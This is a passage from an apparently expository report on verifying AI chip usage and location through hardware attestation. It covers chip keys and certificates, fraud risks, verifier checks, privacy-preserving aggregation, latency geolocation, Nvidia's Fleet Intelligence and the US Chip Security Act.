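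The Blackwell chips that followed the H100 also attest through a chain that ends at Nvidia's root, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia lists the on-chip root of trust as new in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Earlier generations could check their firmware but lacked this component, so they would probably need extra hardware to sign usage reports.

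**Intel.** SGX is a trusted execution environment on Intel processors. According to *SinClave* (2023), Intel generates each processor's provisioning secret and keeps a copy for later identification. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that, according to older Intel documentation, the copy is stored in a security module in a protected data centre. It adds that Intel no longer documents this secret.

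Accounts differ on how the other secret, the Root Seal Key, is created. Intel states that it burns a randomly generated key into the fuses and then removes all traces of it from its own systems. According to *SinClave*, the processor generates the key itself, so Intel never knows it. In Intel's version, a copy existed for a time, and outsiders have only the company's word that it is gone.

The key that Intel certifies appears to depend on the secret that Intel kept. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, it is derived from the Root Provisioning Key, which Intel knows. According to heise online, it is derived from both secrets, in which case Intel could not recalculate it. Intel's documentation states that when a server with several processors first starts, the processors generate shared keys and send them, encrypted, to Intel's registration service, which uses them to calculate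 the public half of the signing key. The service could presumably calculate the private half too.

**AMD.** SEV-SNP protects virtual machines on AMD's server processors. enclaive's *TCB Versioning* explains that the chip makes its signing key from its fused secret and the version numbers of its firmware. According to enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*, a chip can calculate the keys for its current version and older ones, but not for newer ones. The chip starts from the secret for the highest version and applies a one-way function, which is impractical to reverse, once for each step down. A verifier must refuse outdated versions, or an old leaked key would remain useful.

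AMD creates each certificate when a customer requests it and does not store it. The customer supplies the chip's identifier and the firmware version numbers, and can obtain a certificate even for firmware that AMD has not yet released. On AMD's Milan and Genoa processors, three of these numbers can run from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255, which allows 2^29, or about 537 million, possible keys per chip. AMD is unlikely to have recorded that many public keys for each chip in the factory. Its service more likely holds a secret from which it can calculate any of them. This is an inference, since some schemes allow a company to derive new public keys without knowing the private ones.

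Intel and AMD can therefore certify a new key without contacting the chip, which is convenient for customers who update thousands of machines. However, both companies can probably also recreate the keys. Nvidia's arrangement is better for usage reports, provided that no copy of the Device Identity Key exists.

AMD also offers cloud companies a key that would be unsuitable for usage reports. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes this key as tied to a cloud provider and a firmware version, and the certificate names the provider instead of the chip. Enclaive explains that the key comes from a seed that AMD's service keeps. A regulator who received 32,000 reports signed with such a key could not tell from the signatures whether they came from 32,000 chips or one.

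Each chip maker acts as its own root authority, and AMD has a separate root key for most of its product lines. Digital Content Protection's *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023) warns that verifiers will have to maintain large databases of these roots with little guidance on which to trust. The company sells certificate services, so it has a commercial interest in raising the problem, but a regulator who accepted reports from several makers would have the same problem.

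### Repair, loss and scrapping

AMD's chip certificates are valid for seven years, but a chip may break, go missing or be scrapped much sooner. The maker can then revoke the certificate, which means telling verifiers to stop accepting it. An H100 verifier checks the status of each certificate in the chain through an online Nvidia service. Intel and AMD publish lists of revoked certificates.

AMD's revocation list can cancel an intermediate certificate but not an individual chip's certificate, which matters for counting chips. A standard revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, and AMD gives all its chip certificates the serial number zero. A regulator would have to keep its own list of revoked chips, using the chip identifier that each certificate also contains.

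Repairs can change a machine's identity. When a technician adds or replaces a processor in an Intel server, Intel's registration service can approve the new processor, and the server then shares its existing keys with it. The owner can instead reset the server, which deletes the old keys and gives the same hardware a new identity. Intel describes this as useful for recycling machines. In a usage-reporting scheme, reports under the old identity would stop and reports under a new one would begin, so the regulator should track the individual processors. Intel's service has the information to do this because every processor signs the registration request with its own key.

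Revoking a chip's key makes verifiers reject its signatures, but the chip can still compute. An operator could report a working chip as scrapped, have its key revoked and use it without sending reports. Before removing a chip from the registry, the regulator should therefore ask for proof, such as the maker's receipt or an inspector's record of its destruction.

### Copied keys and chips that do not exist

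Key creation and certification can fail in ways that a verifier would not notice from the signatures. Suppose an operator obtains a copy of chip 4471's key from someone at the maker. The chip does 3.0 × 10^20 operations in week 12, but the operator uses the copied key on a laptop to sign a report of 1.0 × 10^20. Copying the key leaves no mark on the chip, and the regulator would discover the fraud only if the genuine report also arrived, giving it two validly signed figures for the same week.

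Checks on copying therefore have to come earlier. An independent laboratory could test randomly chosen finished chips to see whether they generate their own keys, whether their random numbers are unpredictable, and whether any debug command releases the private key. This is easier when outsiders can read the design. Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposal recommends an open root-of-trust design, either OpenTitan or Caliptra, for its guarantee processor. Laboratories already test smart cards and security modules under schemes such as Common Criteria and FIPS 140, but they generally examine a product the maker submits rather than samples from every batch. Regular sampling of AI chips for a regulator remains a proposal.

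Sampling finds common faults more easily than rare ones. If a fraction f of chips is faulty, a test of n random chips finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of chips are faulty, testing 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty chip. If one chip in 10,000 is faulty, the same chance requires about 30,000 tests. Testing a chip also cannot reveal a copy of its key in the maker's data centre. Where the design depends on such a copy, as Intel's does and AMD's probably does, auditors would have to inspect the maker's security modules.

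A factory employee could also commit fraud without copying a key, by generating a key pair on a laptop and sending the public half to the certificate authority as if it had come from a new chip. The authority would then certify a chip that does not exist. An operator could use the private key to sign reports of low usage while running the actual work on a real chip that has no registry entry.

The remedy is to compare the number of certificates issued with the number of chips produced. Suppose the foundry delivers 100,000 chips, 20,000 fail their tests and the factory packages the other 80,000. If the authority has issued 80,050 certificates, the extra 50 need explaining. The foundry's count is useful because it comes from a different company than the chip's designer. For example, TSMC fabricates the chips that Nvidia designs, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

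Checking totals is not enough, though, because the employee could withhold certificates from 50 working chips and issue those certificates to 50 software keys, leaving the total at 80,000. An auditor would also have to pick serial numbers at random, find the chips and have each one sign a fresh random number while connected directly to the auditor's equipment. A dishonest factory could also record working chips as failures. Destroying all the recorded failures in front of a witness would keep those chips from being used.

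Intel already does part of this check. Its registration service compares every processor in a new multi-processor server with a database of the certificates Intel has issued, and it refuses to register the server if any processor's certificate is missing or revoked. An unregistered server still runs, but it can't attest. This stops an outsider from registering a processor that doesn't exist, but it wouldn't stop an Intel employee who could add entries to the database. An outside audit that reconciled certificates with the foundry's output would be new.

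The factory can also make the employee's fraud harder. It could give each test machine its own signing key, stored in a security module. The authority could then accept requests only from known machines and count how many each had sent. The factory could also require two people to approve unusual requests, so that one dishonest employee could not approve them alone.

### A stolen authority key

A thief who steals the authority's signing key can certify any number of software keys on a private computer, without needing the factory. Reconciling the maker's records with production won't detect this, because the records will show nothing unusual.

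If an intermediate key is stolen, the manufacturer can limit the damage by using its root key to revoke it. But this also invalidates the certificates of legitimate chips issued under that key. AMD could issue replacements on request under a new intermediate key. The H100 stores its identity certificate on the chip, so Nvidia would have to deliver new certificates to the verifiers or the chips.

A witnessed key ceremony reduces the risk that someone steals the root key when it is created. People from several organisations watch as a security module generates the key, and they record each step. They also share out the credentials that activate the module, so that no one person can use it alone. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, runs such ceremonies for the root key of the domain-name system and publishes recordings. AMD's specification mentions security modules, but not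 how AMD created its root keys or who was present.

Governments that distrust each other might insist on attending the ceremony where a chip's signing key is created. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest building new, narrow-purpose verification hardware for data centres. Both sides could witness the creation of these devices' keys, which is no longer possible for chips already in use.

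A public append-only log of certificates could reveal a key theft that happened after the ceremony. Verifiers would refuse any certificate that came without proof that it was in the log. A thief would therefore have to publish each false certificate, and the maker could see that it was not one of its own. The log repeatedly combines its entries in pairs with a hash function until a single fingerprint remains. Anyone who has saved that fingerprint can detect a later change to an old entry. To prove that one certificate is among ten million, the log's operator needs to supply only 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

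Major web browsers already require such logs for the certificates of public websites. The Trusted Computing Group recommends them for the software that cloud operators run on AI machines, but acknowledges that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspects the entries. Someone would also need to inspect a log of chip certificates, preferably someone other than the chip maker, whose employees might be issuing false certificates.

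A public log of this kind appears to be only an idea for AI chips, and current practice would have to change to allow it. AMD makes a new certificate for each request and keeps none, so its log would need one permanent entry per chip instead of one per certificate. Makers may also object that competitors would learn from the number of entries how many chips each maker had produced.

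## Signing a usage report and checking it

Once a verifier has the certified public key of chip 4471, it can check anything the chip signs. But the short report used as an example so far, "chip 4471, week 12, 3.0 × 10^20 operations", leaves out details that an operator could exploit. No standard format for usage reports seems to exist. A report that allows all the checks described below would need about seven fields:

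| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 4471 | Links the report to a certificate and a registry entry |
| Firmware fingerprint | Hash of version 8 | Identifies the code that handled the count |
| Period | Week 12 | Gives the dates the count covers |
| Opening reading | 3.3 × 10^21 | The counter at the start of the week |
| Closing reading | 3.6 × 10^21 | The counter at the end of the week |
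| Sequence number | 12 | Exposes gaps between reports |
| Random number | Chosen by the verifier | Shows that the chip signed after the verifier chose it |

The chip's work for the week is the closing reading minus the opening one, or 3.0 × 10^20 operations. The verifier can also check that each report's opening reading matches the previous report's closing reading, so that no work between reports is left out. The counter needs more than 64 bits, because a 64-bit counter can only reach about 1.8 × 10^19, which an H100 at half speed would reach in ten hours. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes for each chip's count, enough for 7.9 × 10^28 operations.

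The chip then calculates

s = Sign(device key, report),

where s is the signature. It covers all seven fields together, so the operator can't combine the count from one week with the random number from another. It doesn't cover anything outside the report, such as who owns the chip, where it is or what it was computing. It also doesn't hide the contents, so the operator would have to encrypt the report to keep others from reading it on the way.

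### Who does what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a general description of attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It defines roles that fit both a usage-reporting scheme and Nvidia's existing system.

| Role | Usage reporting | Nvidia's GPU attestation |
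|---|---|---|
| Attester: produces the signed evidence | AI chip | GPU |
| Endorser: vouches for the attester | Maker | Nvidia, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider: supplies approved fingerprints | Maker or an auditor | Nvidia |
| Verifier: checks the evidence | Regulator or a separate body | Nvidia's online service, or software the customer runs |
| Relying party: acts on the result | Regulator | Customer |

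A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes how a customer gets a signed report from a GPU and checks it. The customer's software generates a random number and asks the GPU's driver for a report. The driver passes the request to a processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements. The software then obtains and checks the GPU's certificates, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. This is the user's own understanding, but the steps match the list of checks in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*.

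Customers can leave the checking to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. Nvidia then vouches for the chip, approves the firmware and judges the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold several roles, but a regulator using this service would have to trust Nvidia at every stage. Intel describes using its own service to check the main processor and Nvidia's to check the GPU. A regulator could also run the checking software itself, but would still depend on Nvidia for certificates and reference values.

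The route the evidence takes also affects what the regulator sees. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a result and presents that result to the relying party. An operator who controls this exchange could collect results for all its chips and present only the convenient ones. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The regulator, as the relying party, would then have a copy of every report the operator submitted, which helps with later investigations but gives the regulator more of the operator's data.

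### The verifier's checks

Each of the verifier's six checks stops a false report that could pass the other five.

The verifier first checks the certificate chain, to rule out a report signed with a key that the operator made on a laptop. It must also look up the chip in its registry. Birkholz and colleagues compare this lookup to the check needed by a company that wants to admit its own laptops to its network, but not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

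The verifier then checks whether the maker has revoked any of the certificates. Without this check, an operator with a leaked key could keep signing reports with any count and firmware fingerprint after the maker had revoked the key. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, its online status service responds in real time. Someone who controlled the connection could replay an old response from before the key was revoked, so Nvidia's list of checks includes confirming that the response contains the same random number as the request. Nvidia also issues a warning when a certificate is on hold. A regulator could set aside that chip's reports until the maker decided what to do.

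The verifier then checks the signature on the report. Without this check, the operator could attach the chip's certificate, which is public, to a report with any figures it liked.

The fourth check is freshness. Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no internal clock and can't trust an external one. Suppose the operator controls the clock that chip 4471 uses. On the first morning of week 12, the operator moves the clock forward a week at a time and has the chip sign ten reports, for weeks 12 to 21, each showing almost no work. The sequence numbers are in order, and the readings are continuous from one report to the next. The operator then sends one report each week while the chip runs at full speed, and the work doesn't show up until the report for week 22.

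The random number prevents this if the verifier releases a new one only at the end of each week, because the chip can't include a number that doesn't exist yet. However, the number shows only that the chip signed the report after the release. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have recorded a value long before signing it. The firmware therefore has to read the counter after the random number arrives, and the verifier relies on the firmware to do so.

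For 10,000 chips, the verifier could send each one a different number and keep track of all the numbers. Alternatively, it could send every chip the same value, which Birkholz and colleagues call an epoch ID, and replace it at regular intervals. They suggest accepting the last few values so that a network delay doesn't invalidate an honest report.

The firmware check compares the fingerprint in the report with a list of approved versions, to catch a genuine chip whose firmware undercounts, for example by counting only every third operation. Secure boot, which makes a chip refuse firmware that the maker hasn't signed, can't replace this check. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that secure boot requires no secret on the chip, only a public key that nobody can overwrite. It therefore can't produce signed evidence for an outsider, and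 it may accept an old version that the maker signed before finding a counting bug.

Nvidia signs its list of reference values and stores it outside the customer's systems, so an operator can't add altered firmware to the list. Its checks also show whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debug facilities are enabled. A regulator would probably reject reports from a chip in debug mode, since debugging tools might be able to change the count. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the approved firmware counts correctly. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software fingerprint becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit of the code.

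The last check is whether the count is plausible. It is meant to catch a chip that has a genuine key and approved firmware but a wrong counter, because of a fault or tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering with meters among the likely attacks. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak for a week does about 6.0 × 10^20 operations, so a higher weekly count needs an explanation, such as a different number format.

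An honest weekly count has no useful lower limit. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an AI chip's utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, so the count could be anywhere from under 6 × 10^18 to about 5.4 × 10^20 operations. If a chip did 3.0 × 10^20 operations and reported 1.0 × 10^20, the false figure would be well within that range.

To catch this, the verifier has to compare the count with other information. Chips that share a training job often do nearly equal amounts of work, so a chip that reports a third of the others' count stands out. The timing and memory tests of Monfared and colleagues might show that a supposedly idle chip is busy. If the operator lowered every chip's count by the same fraction, comparing the chips would not reveal it, and the verifier would need an outside measurement such as electricity use.

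The verifier can also compare the total with the jobs the operator has declared, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls compute accounting. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the measured use, there is little room for a large undeclared job. But chips often repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so they do more operations than the model's design requires, and an operator could claim that a hidden training run was this kind of overhead. The verifier could limit the ratio of measured operations to those the design requires. With a limit of 1.3, a job that requires 8.0 × 10^24 operations by design could account for at most 1.04 × 10^25 measured operations.

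A regulator should treat a failed check as a reason to ask questions, since the cause may be a bug. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single bad attestation signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. It also notes that attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only logs results that nobody reads.

### What ordinary attestation leaves out

Attestation normally covers only a chip's identity and software, so two H100s with the same firmware would give equivalent results even if one had been idle all month and the other had been training a model. Nvidia's current list has 31 detailed entries for each GPU, including its model, identity, driver version and certificate status, but none is a count of operations or hours.

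RFC 9334's definition of evidence includes telemetry, so it can cover usage figures. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed using attestation for this purpose. A chip's user could use a trusted execution environment to prove how much computation a training run used, without revealing sensitive data. The report also cautioned that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

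Four things would have to be added to Nvidia's system to produce a usage report:

- **A monotonic counter.** This is a counter that can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. With an ordinary register, the operator could restart the chip in the middle of the week and lose the earlier work.
- **A protected path from the counter to the signer.** Birkholz and colleagues point out that a common type of security chip doesn't collect measurements itself, and relies on another component to supply them. A device key that signed whatever number the driver supplied would show only what the driver had supplied.
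- **A restricted signing function.** The firmware should use the reporting key only for reports it has filled in from the counter. If other software could have any text signed, the operator could write its own report.
- **A tested counter.** Somebody has to run known workloads on sample chips and compare the counts with the true number of operations.

An approximation may be possible with existing parts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that on Blackwell systems, a customer can run software in a protected virtual machine on the main processor, connected to the GPU by an encrypted link, and can check evidence from both. If the GPU makes its counters available in this mode, a monitoring program in that virtual machine could read them and sign the result. The verifier would check the program's fingerprint as well as the GPU's firmware.

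That would prevent the rest of the server from accessing the reading, though perhaps not completely. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that some coordination signals in Nvidia's protected mode remain exposed in shared memory, and that attackers could in some cases use them to manipulate operations. A bigger weakness is that the operator could run its training outside the protected mode, where the monitoring program could not detect it. A counter on the chip would record the work in either mode.

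### Combining reports from 10,000 chips

The regulator could receive and check every chip's report, since 10,000 chips produce only 3 megabytes a week if each report takes up 300 bytes with its signature. The main reason to combine the reports is that the operator may not want to hand over 10,000 individual counts.

The operator could have one trusted machine in the data centre check the reports, add up the counts and sign the total. The regulator would then have to trust the software on that machine as well as the chips. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a large network router, in which one main module, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and sends it to the verifier.

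A hash tree avoids this. It works like the certificate log described earlier, except that each entry also carries a count. For each chip, the operator calculates

h = H(report, s, r),

where H is a hash function and r is a secret random number that prevents anyone from recovering the report by guessing. The operator then combines the entries in pairs. Each pair has a hash and a subtotal:

h(pair) = H(h(left), c(left), h(right), c(right))

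c(pair) = c(left) + c(right),

where c is the number of operations. It combines the pairs in the same way until one hash and one total remain. With 10,000 chips this takes 14 rounds. The operator sends the final hash and the total, here 3.0 × 10^24 operations for the week, and keeps the reports.

Later, an inspector picks chip 4471 and asks for its entry. The operator hands over the report, its signature, the number r, and the 14 hashes and subtotals (about 600 bytes) needed to recalculate the final result. The inspector runs the usual checks on the report and repeats the additions. If the operator has changed the entry since sending the final hash, the result won't match.

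A large lie is easy to catch this way. Suppose the operator wants to report 2.4 × 10^24 operations instead of 3.0 × 10^24. No entry can be below zero, so it has to wipe out the counts of at least 2,000 chips, or reduce the counts of even more. An inspector who opens 20 random entries has a chance of

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 98.8%

of finding a false one. The inspector must choose the entries after receiving the final hash, and must treat a missing report as a failed check. The tree says nothing about chips that the operator left out, which the regulator has to find by other means.

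This method still reveals some extra information, because the 14 subtotals include the count of the chip paired with number 4471 and show how much work larger groups of chips did.

### What usage figures reveal

Suppose a competitor sees that the operator's weekly total was 3.0 × 10^24 operations for three weeks and then fell to 0.4 × 10^24. The competitor could guess that a training run of about 9 × 10^24 operations has just finished and that a new model may be coming soon. Totals over a longer period would show how quickly the operator was adding chips.

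Individual counts reveal more. A group of chips with nearly identical counts probably worked on the same job, so its size suggests how many chips the operator can use together. Comparing each count with the chip's peak speed shows how fully the chip was used. A developer whose training software reaches 50% utilisation when its competitors reach 35% has a valuable advantage and would rather not disclose it.

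More frequent reports would also reveal the kind of work the chips were doing, since the classifiers described earlier could often identify it from readings taken about every second. A weekly count would reveal much less, so choosing a reporting period is partly a decision about confidentiality.

The other fields in the report are sensitive too. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows which devices run weak firmware can target them. Whoever checks a report also learns from it; Nvidia's attestation service, for example, collects IP addresses and the unique identities of GPUs. If it also checked usage reports, Nvidia would learn how much work each customer's chips were doing, and customers that design competing chips would presumably object. Nvidia runs the service in a protected environment that can itself be attested, and promises to delete the data when it no longer needs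 it.

### Ways to limit what the regulator sees

The simplest remedy is to report less detail. An independent verifier could check all the reports and tell the regulator only whether each operator's total was above or below 10^25 operations. The regulator could then no longer add up figures from different operators. If two operators each used 6 × 10^24 operations to train one model jointly, the regulator would not know that the model had passed the threshold. It would also depend on the verifier to spot any chip with a suspiciously low count.

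With a hash tree, the regulator receives a total and can inspect individual entries later. Petrie and Aarne describe a more intrusive version, in which the hardware stores hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. In an audit, the developer has to produce the matching memory contents, along with the code and data that explain how the computation got from each snapshot to the next. The auditor can then see what the chip was computing, which no counter could show. But the developer has to expose its code and model, and even skilled engineers may need a long time to find carefully hidden violations.

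Petrie and Aarne also suggest keeping detailed logs on site and either opening them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing them after a fixed delay. By then the operator's secrets are less sensitive, but the evidence is also less useful. A regulator that receives the logs six months late can punish a violation but can't stop the training run.

Alternatively, software in the flexHEG guarantee processor could examine the detailed records on site and send out only a verdict. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a language model to search the logs for disguised work. The regulator could not examine the records itself, so it would have to rely on software that will sometimes be wrong. Petrie and Aarne propose that, after a false alarm, an operator unwilling to reveal its real work could instead show that some harmless job sets off the same alarm.

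An operator that sees the verdicts could also keep adjusting a forbidden job until the software accepts it. To discourage this, the regulator could improve the software from time to time and run it again on old logs, since a later version might catch a violation that an earlier one missed. This works only if the chips keep their logs and the operator cares about being caught later.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator could use one to prove that it has valid reports from 10,000 different certified chips, all containing this week's random number, and that the counts in them add up to less than 10^25. The regulator would not see the individual counts or have to trust a machine in the data centre to add them up, but it would still have to trust the counters and keys on the chips.

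No such proof for chip usage appears to exist. O'Gara and colleagues treat large-scale cryptographic proofs for AI work across many GPUs as an open research problem. A proof about usage reports should be a much smaller task than a proof about the training itself, because it covers 10,000 signatures and one sum instead of 10^25 operations. But the regulator would learn only the answer to the question it asked, so it wouldn't find out that a chip had a faulty counter if it hadn't asked for a comparison between neighbouring chips. The operator could attach the proof to the final hash of a hash tree, so that an inspector could still open individual reports if other evidence raised doubts.

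## Location and inventory reports that chips already send

Signed usage counts are still a proposal, but some AI chips already send a remote verifier signed evidence of their identity. The US government also wants to know where exported chips are. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get round them by reselling chips imported legally into a third country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes shell companies in countries such as Malaysia that relabel the chips, ship them to China and disappear. He puts the largest shipments at around 10,000 GPUs. To catch smugglers, a regulator has to find out whether a chip is still in the country its buyer declared.

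### Locating a chip by the speed of light

IAPS considers delay measurements more promising than having a chip report its own position from GPS. According to its *Location Verification for AI Chips*, faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. In a delay measurement, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and then checks the signature.

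If the round trip took time t, the distance d between the server and the chip satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2,

where v is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, the limit is 1,500 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because radio signals travel through air at almost that speed and an operator could set up a radio link.

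Suppose the owner of chip 4471 has declared that it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A round trip through fibre would take at least 3 milliseconds, and network detours and signing might raise that to 10. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel only 1,500 km each way in that time, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of Singapore, an area that includes several countries. This rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away, and the Chinese mainland, which is further. A reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds.

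An operator can't make a chip look closer to the landmark server by adding delay, because a longer round trip only widens the circle in which the chip might be. The chip also can't answer before the random number reaches it, because it can't guess the number. A relay computer next to the server wouldn't help, since it would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the signature. But a copied private key would defeat the check, because a laptop in Singapore could use it to answer at once while the chip ran in China. Location checks, like usage reports, therefore depend on keeping the device key secret.

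The time the chip takes to sign also widens the circle. Five milliseconds of signing adds 750 km to the vacuum limit. The verifier could subtract a typical signing time, but an operator who made the chip sign faster could then move it farther away undetected.

One fast reply to one server can be enough to show that a chip is outside a restricted country. Locating the chip is harder, because the verifier needs replies to several servers and has to estimate a distance from each delay. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. The estimates usually allow for congestion and indirect routes, and an operator can exploit that allowance. If the verifier assumes that signals average 100,000 km a second, it reads a round-trip delay of 10 milliseconds as 500 km. A chip on a private, direct fibre line could be almost twice as far away. IAPS warns about this use of "dark fibre",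 spare cable that a company can use without sharing it.

IAPS estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1,000,000 to set up and maintain for several years, or less than $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. The estimate seems plausible because the chips can already sign messages and the verifier mainly needs servers in suitable places, although IAPS acknowledges that these are difficult to choose. Transformer reported in September 2025 that the method had worked in a demonstration on Nvidia H100s.

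A slow reply may mean that the chip is in China, or that a damaged cable sent the signal on a detour. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in a warehouse. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay checks offer little visibility during shipping and storage, before anyone has switched the chips on. This gap matters because investigators cited by Transformer found that smuggling typically happens in transit.

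Avellar therefore suggests using delay checks as a first filter and following up anomalies with a video call or a visit. Visits are the most reliable but need staff, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has few to spare. On a video call, an auditor tells the customer where to point the camera. This costs less, but the customer could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

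### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, is the closest thing to usage reporting now in service. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, mainly to keep their machines working and in use. The company also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. In May 2026, it made the service generally available, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs.

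The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent records each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and errors, along with information about the server's main processor, disks, network and drivers. It can send these readings to a remote service or write them to local files.

Nvidia's *Architecture* page traces the readings from the GPU through the driver and two layers of monitoring software to the agent. All of this software runs on the host, which the operator controls. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects, but a dishonest customer could edit the code and run the altered version.

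The GPU itself signs only the measurements of its firmware and configuration, which the agent sends to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service for checking. Nvidia runs this check daily or whenever the customer asks.

| Information | Where it comes from | Does the chip sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU identity and firmware | The GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips |
| Utilisation, power and temperature | Driver and monitoring software on the host | Nvidia describes no signature |
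| Location group on the dashboard | The customer's own choice | No |
| Location for government audits | Reportedly, timed messages to Nvidia's servers | Nvidia has not explained the method |

The location group is only a label. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* calls it a "compute zone", and it can stand for a data centre, a state or a country. A newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a zone. If a customer moved a Blackwell GPU from Kuala Lumpur to Hainan and reconnected it, the label would still read Kuala Lumpur. The integrity check would probably still pass, because it tests the chip's firmware, not its location.

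Measuring a chip's location requires something like the timed challenge. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to do this, as The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* recounts. The software reportedly times messages between a customer's machines and Nvidia's servers and uses the GPUs' confidential computing features, which protect data from the operator. Nvidia had not yet formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling*.

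Fleet Intelligence also covers older chips poorly. It monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 but doesn't attest them, so it accepts their readings without a signature from the chip. It doesn't support earlier generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which traced $13.4 million worth of A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips along regional smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025. Of these, Fleet Intelligence supports only the H100. The H100 has a device key and can attest in other Nvidia services, so Nvidia could perhaps add H100 attestation to Fleet Intelligence through software.

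### From an option to a condition of sale

In 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the service if they wanted to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware relayed in November. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips. Participation otherwise remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

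On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a wider requirement that some overseas specialist AI cloud providers, often called neoclouds, use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to the company's figures in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That number is small for the industry, since a single customer in Heim and colleagues' example used more than half as many.

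TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not give a start date or explain how it would verify locations during an audit. The article also fairly objects that the number of GPUs covered shows how widely customers have adopted the software, not how well it would detect a diverted chip.

Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It can still refuse to sell them more chips. Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that the company's general counsel put one customer on a no-sale list after the customer blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising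 Senate hearing* (2026). The threat of losing future sales works on a customer who wants more chips, but a shell company that plans to disappear after one delivery has little reason to fear it.

The Commerce Department will depend heavily on Nvidia in these audits. Nvidia has several roles in attestation, stores the results, and earns money from the customers being audited. An auditor could check the record independently by visiting a site and comparing the serial numbers in the racks with those in the software.

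### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would legally require such checks for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The original Senate text on the US Congress website would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

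In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a more flexible text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have a year to issue a final rule requiring a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The exporter could use several methods:

- on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
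- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company that keeps them under its continuous control or from another body that the department considers reliable
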